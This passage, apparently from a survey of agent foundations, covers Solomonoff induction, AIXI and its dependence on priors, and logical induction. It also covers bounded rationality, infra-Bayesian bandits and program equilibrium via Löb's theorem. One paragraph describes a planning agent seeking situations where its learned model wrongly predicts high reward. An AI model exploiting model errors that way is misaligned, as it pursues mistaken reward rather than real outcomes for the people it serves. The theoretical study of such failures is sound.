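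The proof uses the fact that μ is one of the hypotheses, so M gives every string at least about 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. A predictor's log loss is −log₂ q bits when it gave probability q to what happened. In total, M loses at most about K(μ) bits more than μ does, and the squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the expected extra loss at that step.

The only condition is that some program can generate data with the true probabilities. The data need not repeat themselves or be independent draws. The condition is weak if physics is computable, but strong if the data come from something that itself reasons with unlimited computation.

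### The choice of machine

Both M and K depend on the universal machine U, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that the shortest program for any string on U is at most c bits longer than on V. The constant is the length of a program that makes U simulate V, and it does not depend on the string. If that program is 100 bits long, changing machines adds at most 100 to the bound on mistakes for a deterministic sequence, which is negligible when predicting a billion digits.

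The constant matters much more when data are scarce. A 100-bit translation can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30, which is enough to reverse almost any initial ranking of hypotheses. Anyone can design a universal machine on which their favourite theory can be written in a single bit. They could also design one whose programs are all longer than a million bits, and the theorem would then no longer guarantee fewer than a million mistakes.

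Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that replacing the fair coin with almost any computable way of generating program bits gives the universal prior of some other machine, provided that every finite program has some probability and no infinite one does. The guarantee therefore holds for many ideas of what counts as short, and doesn't show that simpler theories are more likely to be true. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg questions whether the approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations.

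### From prediction to action

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent, which he named AIXI. At each step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. If the agent will live for m steps, AIXI chooses

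a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)

ξ is the universal prior for interaction, the total weight 2^−ℓ(p) of all programs p that print the percepts e_1…e_m when they receive the actions a_1…a_m. The bracket before it contains the rewards still to come. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, and each "max" picks the best action at the next step given what the agent will have seen by then. "Argmax" gives the action a_t that makes the whole expression largest. AIXI considers every future course of events and weights its reward by the total weight of the programs consistent with both the past and that future.

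Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. According to a 10-bit program, the right lever always gives 0, and according to a 12-bit program, it always gives 1. If no other programs matter, the 10-bit program has a probability of 4/5 and the 12-bit program 1/5. With one step left, AIXI pulls the left lever, since the right one has an expected reward of only 0.2. But pulling the right lever once would show which program is correct. With m steps left, trying the right lever first and then using the better one gives an expected total reward of 0.2 + 0.6(m − 1), compared with 0.5m for always pulling the left. AIXI explores when doing so increases its expected total reward under its prior, so it tries the right lever first if it has five or more steps left.

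In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define the intelligence of any policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν, usually with less weight on rewards in the distant future. A policy scores highly if it gets high reward in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI has the highest possible score when the measure and the agent use the same prior, because Υ is then the expected reward under that prior.

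This definition is the closest thing in the theory of agents to the universal Turing machine. AIXI considers every computable environment, much as a universal machine can imitate every machine, so nobody has to list the tasks in advance. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently discovered the measure of complexity that the definition uses. The definition leads to useful theorems, at least for prediction. It also avoids one difficulty with utility functions. The stone from the previous section maximises some utility function, but here the reward comes from the environment, so a stone does badly in any environment that gives no reward for doing nothing.

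But because the reward comes from outside, the measure shows how well a system would pursue a goal we gave it, not whether it has a goal of its own. AIXI is also not among the computable hypotheses it considers, which causes problems when it has to reason about itself or similar agents. And the stone's low score depends on the choice of machine.

### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's performance can depend heavily on which universal Turing machine defines its prior, so there is no invariance theorem for AIXI. Their proof constructs universal priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly.

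The first is the indifference prior, for an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions. The machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key. At step k, if the k-th bit of the key is 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it on. All keys have the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of percepts. AIXI then assigns all policies the same value, and its actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

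The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy π, such as doing nothing. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". If the ordinary mixture has 1% as much weight as the environment with hell, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Even if deviating would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its error because both hypotheses make the same predictions while it follows π.

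A predictor with a bad prior recovers because it sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took. AIXI therefore learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it doesn't take. A prior that discourages an action also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct the prior.

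The same construction undermines the intelligence measure. If AIXI plans with a different prior from the one that defines the measure, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. A suitable choice of universal prior for the measure can also bring any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. This includes the stone's policy of doing nothing, which is computable.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. Roughly, wherever two policies act differently, some computable environment rewards the first policy's action and punishes the second's. The class of environments is so large that it includes one to suit any behaviour, much as every policy maximises some utility function.

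Leike and Hutter call the machine behind the indifference prior unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer, and one could argue that nobody would choose such a machine. But they see no answer yet to which universal machine is the natural one, and they conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine. Gödel praised Turing's concept for not depending on such a choice. In prediction, enough data can make up for a bad choice, but the choice may determine which data an agent ever receives.

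An agent can reduce the problem by exploring more than its prior recommends. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) cites guarantees from 2016 for an agent of this kind. However, such an agent will sometimes test whether an action leads to hell in environments where it does.

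### Why no simple program can do the same

AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor are exactly defined, but no computer can carry them out. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x, and Turing's proof about machines that print a given symbol shows that no general method can find this out. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add the weight of each one that has printed x. The total rises towards M(x), but the computer can never calculate how far below M(x) it still is.

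The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed with a diagonal argument that no computable substitute can match the guarantee. For any computable predictor, there is a binary sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the one to which the predictor assigns the higher probability. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and reverse its answers. Sterkenburg uses a generalisation of this argument to show that Solomonoff's approach does not meet its own computability requirements.

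*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) concludes that powerful predictors exist but must be complex. The program that writes the hostile sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that eventually learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

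It is also difficult to prove that a particular predictor is powerful. Suppose a formal system could prove, for some very large n, that a certain predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search the system's proofs and output the first predictor with such a proof. This program needs to contain only n and the system's rules, so it would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts Legg's theorem. A system that proves only truths can therefore prove such claims only up to some limit on n, although predictors beyond the limit exist.

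In *Paradigms for computation*, Cole Wyeth points out two ways around the theorem. Solomonoff induction avoids it because it is not an algorithm. Language models avoid it because a fairly simple training procedure turns a huge amount of text into a very complicated predictor. Similarly, a simple program could read the beginning of its input as the code of a learning algorithm and then run that algorithm on the rest. Legg's adversarial sequence defeats a predictor only if whoever constructs the sequence knows everything the predictor has learned.

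### Evidence from language models

A trained language model can pick up a new pattern from its input text without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have proposed that it approximates Solomonoff's predictor. Theory provides a reason to expect something similar. Suppose one repeatedly draws a source at random, lets it produce a sequence, and trains a network to predict each symbol from the earlier ones. A network with the lowest possible average log loss predicts like a mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often they were drawn and how well they fit the data so far. If the sources are random programs, this mixture approximates M.

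Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate a universal predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained five kinds of network on outputs of up to 256 symbols. The networks never saw the programs, but they predicted new outputs better than a rough benchmark based on the programs' lengths. In a separate experiment on data for which the optimal predictor is known, the largest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matched that predictor. Training on program outputs also slightly improved transformers' performance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. But transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, which a universal predictor would handle.

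The opposite test is whether a model trained on ordinary text can predict the output of random programs. This came up in the discussion of Alex Altair's *Agent foundations*, a post comparing the field with the theory of computation. A critic doubted that the field's idealised models had any connection with real systems. Wyeth replied with a prediction that language models would do reasonably well on such data without extra training, and said that they apparently do. The test used GPT-2, a series of models from 2019, and 10,000 binary sequences from random programs. The models easily beat simple statistical predictors that look only at the last few digits, and came close to a transformer trained on program outputs. But the larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than the smaller ones, although one might expect them to be if training on text brought models steadily closer to universal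 prediction. Wyeth described the evidence as very loose.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tests whether training on the output of random computation prepares a model for real data. Bloem passed random characters through randomly initialised neural networks, fed some of the results through further networks, and trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. The transformers then had to predict text from Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which they had seen. Bloem compared them with a Markov model, a stricter baseline than random guessing. It predicts each character from at most the five before it and learns from the same context as the transformer. The transformers did substantially better than the Markov model, and larger ones did better still. When Bloem trained one of them further on Wikipedia or the Linux source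 code, it reached its final level of performance about a million training sequences sooner than a model starting from scratch.

On most of the artificial test data, however, the transformers did not beat the Markov model. They failed to learn a source that repeatedly writes six random bits and then the same six in reverse, even though a very short program can produce this pattern. Bloem concedes that calling the method universal is a slight overstatement. A bias toward patterns that are common in both text and computation would explain most of these results, even if the method has nothing close to Solomonoff's guarantee.

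Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue on theoretical grounds that the training and predictions of language models approximate universal induction. How much this would imply depends on how good the approximation is. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose average log loss in training exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most η bits per sequence. The extra prediction error is at most of order η when averaged over sources in the proportions used for training, but for a single source μ it can be of order η·2^K(μ), which grows exponentially with the source's complexity K(μ).

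Their proof uses an opening string that is very rare in training. Suppose the mixture gives the string a probability of one in a million, and we replace the 1,000 predictions after it with coin flips. The average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits, which no ordinary test would detect. But in an environment where the data always begin with that string, the model makes 1,000 random guesses. Good average results, such as those of Grau-Moya and colleagues, therefore cannot show that a network learns every computable source, which is the property that makes Solomonoff's predictor universal.

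The problem is worse for an agent that plans with such a model, because its own choices affect which predictions it relies on. Suwandi shows that the possible error for a single environment gains a further factor κ, which measures how much more often the agent reaches a situation than the training data did. A planner tends to seek situations where its model predicts high rewards, including those where the prediction is a mistake that training never corrected. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.001, the model's estimate of a plan's value can be wrong by up to 0.19 even when no situation is more than 100 times as common under the plan as in training. Any chance of reaching situations beyond that limit adds to the possible error.

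## Reasoning with limited computation

The definitions so far assume unlimited computation, and so does ordinary probability theory. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the definition of π, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, meaning that the first cannot be true while the second is false. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7, even if they have never calculated it. By the same argument, they must give every theorem a probability of 1. Philosophers call the assumption that reasoners do this logical omniscience.

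*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the output of a computer whose program we know. If the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only an observation can remove it. If we know the input but haven't worked out what the program does with it, the uncertainty is logical, and we can reduce it by thinking.

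The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. He later gave the name "dynamic probabilities" to the estimates of a reasoner with limited time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that these estimates cannot satisfy the standard axioms. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking considered weaker rules, which require B to be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. These rules don't determine which probabilities to assign before there is a proof. Hacking also wanted to weaken the Dutch book argument. Under its usual form, anyone who is not logically omniscient is irrational, because a bookmaker who has done a calculation can inflict a sure loss on someone who hasn't.

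### A market in unproved sentences

Logical induction weakens the Dutch book argument by limiting the bookmaker's computing power. It uses a market in sentences of arithmetic, where a share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day, and the reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. For example, on day n it might list every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.

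A trader is a rule that decides, from the day and the prices so far, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A trader's holdings have a possible value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

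Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 100, the trader has risked 50 dollars by then. From that day on, every purchase brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the deductive process has published "A or B", but arithmetic can prove neither A nor B. If shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents, ten of each cost 5 dollars. They are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining labelling, because each labelling makes at least one of the two sentences true. The criterion therefore constrains even the prices of sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute.

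Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one trader, giving later ones less weight. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too, so limiting the combined trader's gains ensures that no trader on the list can exploit them.

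Such prices exist only because the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would always profit. But a trader whose orders change continuously must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price. This lets a logical inductor assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction.

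### What the criterion implies

Consider a sequence of sentences of the form "the k-th digit of π is a 7", where k grows so fast that nobody can calculate the digits in time. If no efficient method can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than one time in ten, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 0.1. If the prices stayed near 0.15 instead, a trader could sell shares in these sentences, waiting for the deductive process to settle earlier ones before selling more. Each sale would bring in about 15 cents and cost 10 cents on average, so the trader would exploit the market.

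Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and there is no general proof that it never prints anything else. For each n, the sentence "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick to write down, but proving it by running the program may take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the price of the n-th such sentence on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas before he could prove them. Levine suggests that an agent use logical induction when it needs some degree of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do but has not found a proof.

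The price of every sentence also converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could profit without limit by buying low and selling high. The final prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that can be refuted, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted. Prices are also calibrated in the long run. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced at about 0.8 converges, it converges to about 80%.

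Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier authors had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. This is strong evidence that the definition is fruitful. One of the missing properties, proposed by Haim Gaifman in 1964, is that a reasoner should become certain of a true general statement as it sees more instances of that statement. No computable method can have this property and obey the laws of probability in the limit.

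But these theorems barely constrain the price of any sentence on a particular day. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with any numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a million days. Also, no program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price takes to get close to 1. If one could, we could test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever lower than it could be that day if the sentence were provable. This would solve the Entscheidungsproblem for arithmetic, which is impossible.

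The algorithm is far too slow for practical use and cannot be directed to focus on a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The criterion also gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out, and no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. In *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth writes that he has never seen a theory of logical uncertainty lead to top results on a practical benchmark. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's predictor, which is also impractical but has the same basic structure as many practical methods that combine the advice of several experts.

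### The best program for a machine

Engineers usually have a particular computer and a deadline, so guarantees about the distant future are of little use to them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that always finds the best move but takes 10^50 times too long. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the costs of deliberation. But choosing the best deliberation also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.

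Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by evaluating whole programs. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs that it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility that results when M runs the program l in these environments. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over L_M. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million, so at least one of them must have the best expected result against a given set of chess opponents under tournament rules.

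The definition is exact, but the best program depends on the machine and the environment. Russell and Subramanian consider a system that must act before a deadline, such as a machine that has to read the address on a letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose one procedure takes 5 seconds and produces a decision worth 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds and produces one worth 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the first procedure has a 0.5 probability of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.25. The second has an expected value of 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the values are 0.375 and 0.455, so the second procedure is better.

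To reduce this dependence, Russell and Subramanian introduced a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. This resembles the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, where changing the universal machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. In Russell and Subramanian's simple model, a program can handle an unknown deadline by running the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, its decision is always at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual distribution of deadlines.

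The definition's dependence on the environment causes a different difficulty. Suppose the only task is to choose between 60 cents and a bet that pays 1 dollar if the 10^100-th binary digit of π is 1. A program that always takes the bet and one that always takes the money are both very short. One of them is bounded-optimal, but we don't know which, because nobody can calculate the digit. To identify it, the designer would have to be logically omniscient, even though the agent doesn't. A designer who wants to treat the digit as uncertain needs a theory of logical uncertainty.

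### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that no theory can specify how best to use a fixed amount of computation on any given problem. They ask instead how an agent should learn from an endless sequence of decisions. In each decision, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is any method that recommends an option and names a reward, called its promise.

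Their criterion requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. It also requires the agent to test any hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent itself estimates. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit. The criterion applies to a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a certain time. Agents with limited computing power can satisfy it.

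Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. This promise is always kept, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so its estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. In the long run, the agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since it must not overestimate, it must actually earn that much, which requires taking the bet when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5.

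The criterion also gives an answer where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what its program will choose. If it will choose the first option, the second is worth 1, so it should choose the second. If it will choose the second, that option is worth 0, so it should choose the first. So no deterministic agent can know the value of both options and choose the better one. An agent that satisfies the criterion receives nothing whenever it takes the second option, and it learns to take the first almost every time.

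The theory covers only the reward from the present decision, not that decision's effects on later ones. It also only weakly constrains how two such agents play a repeated game against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the agents can settle into any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each agent at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

### Worlds that fit no hypothesis

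All these agents are smaller than their environments, which is a problem for any learner that relies on one of its hypotheses being true, as Solomonoff's predictor does. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in the class may have to lie outside it. If Bob uses such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses describes him.

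Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis could specify that every second digit of a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. Formally, such a hypothesis is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. The agent values each option at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, and chooses the option with the highest value.

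Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, and it judges each bet by its worst-case expected value. A bet that wins 1 dollar on heads and loses 1 dollar on tails is worst when the chance of heads is 0.3, which gives an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 dollars. The opposite bet has the same worst-case value, so the agent declines both. It would accept a bet that wins 2.50 dollars on heads and loses 1 dollar on tails, since the worst-case value is 0.05 dollars. An agent with a single probability for heads would accept one of the two even bets, or be indifferent to both.

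The worst-case rule conflicts with the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The agent prefers no bet to either a bet on heads or a bet on tails. By independence, it should also prefer no bet to a gamble in which a die roll gives it one of the two bets with equal chances. But that gamble has an expected value of 0 whatever the coin's bias, so the agent is indifferent. As Kosoy and Pathak note, other natural axioms on preferences lead to the worst-case rule. The rule also differs from Nau's treatment of incomplete preferences, under which an agent with the same set of probabilities could not compare either even bet with no bet.

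The newest results concern learning in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks one of many options, called arms, and observes an outcome. In the robust version, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary secretly selects the true hypothesis at the start, and in each round it selects the outcome's distribution from the credal set that this hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent that knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The agent's regret over T rounds is T·V* minus its expected total reward.

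*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), by Kosoy, had already established regret of order √T for a large class of these problems, but it did not limit the learner's computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that runs in polynomial time and achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are linear and the average outcomes satisfy unknown linear equations. At this rate, 100 times as many rounds lead to only about 10 times as much total regret. No learner can have a better rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which order √T is known to be the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so they have no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

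A simpler version of their learner, with regret of order T^(2/3), shows how it can succeed without identifying the true hypothesis. The learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each arm. It chooses the arm with the best worst case under this estimate, plays it for a block of rounds, and averages the results. If the average lies outside the estimate, the learner enlarges the estimate to include it. It may never observe some of the bad outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, but these do no harm if the adversary never uses them.

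These bounds measure the agent against a modest standard, since a hypothesis that allows very bad outcomes has a low V*. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), for example, some hypotheses make a guarantee only about one recommended action in each situation. Low regret then means only that the agent does about as well as the guarantee.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares an infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary Bayesian one on a two-armed bandit. In a risky world, the arm that usually gives the higher reward has some chance of yielding −1,000, while in a safe world neither arm has this risk. The Bayesian agent did badly when its assumptions about the world were wrong, and Thompson sampling reduced its regret only slightly. In a fairly safe setting, however, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially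 higher regret than the classical agents because it kept guarding against the risky world.

### One notion or several

These definitions can disagree about the same choice. Suppose an agent can choose either 40 cents or a bet that pays 1 dollar if a remote binary digit of π is 1. After many such offers, an agent that satisfies the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues takes the bet, and so does an agent that maximises expected value using a logical inductor's prices. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis puts the chance of a 1 between 0.3 and 0.7 takes the 40 cents, because the bet's worst-case expected value is 30 cents. If there is only one offer, the bounded-optimal program takes whichever option happens to pay more.

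Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality arguably express one notion, applied first to belief and then to choice. Both require that no method in a chosen class can outdo the reasoner forever. Oesterheld and colleagues followed Garrabrant and colleagues in defining this class by a time limit, so the two are hardly independent attempts. Bounded optimality is a different notion because it ranks finished programs by results their designer may be unable to calculate. Infra-Bayesianism differs from both notions in how it treats uncertainty, and an agent with unlimited computation could use it too.

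One could reply that the definitions answer different questions, and that a full theory of bounded rationality, if we should expect a simple one at all, would combine them. Nobody had to combine the lambda calculus with Turing machines, because both can compute the same functions.

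## Programs that reason about programs

The agents in the last two sections mostly try to predict an environment that does not predict them. When the environment contains other agents, each agent's best action can depend on what the others will do, which can depend on what they expect it to do. The simplest exact version of this situation is a game between two programs that can read each other's source code. Each program can then search for proofs about the other's code.

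### Copies that cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

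Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they play only once, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each player then gets 1 point, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

This changes if each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, who recount this history in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), call the program CliqueBot. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different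 one. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate, because a player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1.

CliqueBot's test is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy, or translates it from C++ into Python, the two programs defect against each other.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If these axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

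When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious, since each copy seems to wait for a proof about the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

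Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence that formalizes "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), then it proves φ. For example, Peano arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" only if it could prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. This is surprising because it seems harmless for a system to assume that its own proofs are correct.

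The proof uses a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable.
2. Then "L is provable" is also provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can carry out.
3. L and "L is provable" together imply φ, so φ is provable.
4. Since □φ → φ, it follows that φ.

These steps prove "if L is provable, then φ", which is L itself. So L is provable, Peano arithmetic can verify this, and φ follows.

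Now let two FairBots play each other, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation in four steps, all inside Peano arithmetic:

1. □B → A and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
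3. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from the first two lines.
4. A and B. This follows from the third line by Löb's theorem.

Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection would seem just as consistent, since neither cooperates if neither finds a proof. The outcome depends on which action each program takes when it finds a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect. Löb's theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect cooperation between programs that reason about each other.

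Two FairBots can cooperate even if they code sentences as numbers in different ways or use proof systems that contradict each other. A FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses the opposite axiom, because both systems contain enough shared arithmetic for the four steps. Gödel gave provability as an example of a notion that depends on the formal system, but FairBots cooperate across a wide range of systems.

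### No best program

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues constructed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against programs that always cooperate, and cannot be exploited.

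The second proof needs a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that a sentence has no proof requires assuming that the system is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues therefore considered a narrower class, modal agents, whose choices depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. The outcome of every match between modal agents is well defined, and a computer can work it out. But the class still contains TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.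 It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which sensibly defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no formal criterion that excludes such opponents and still ranks the remaining programs.

### Proofs of limited length

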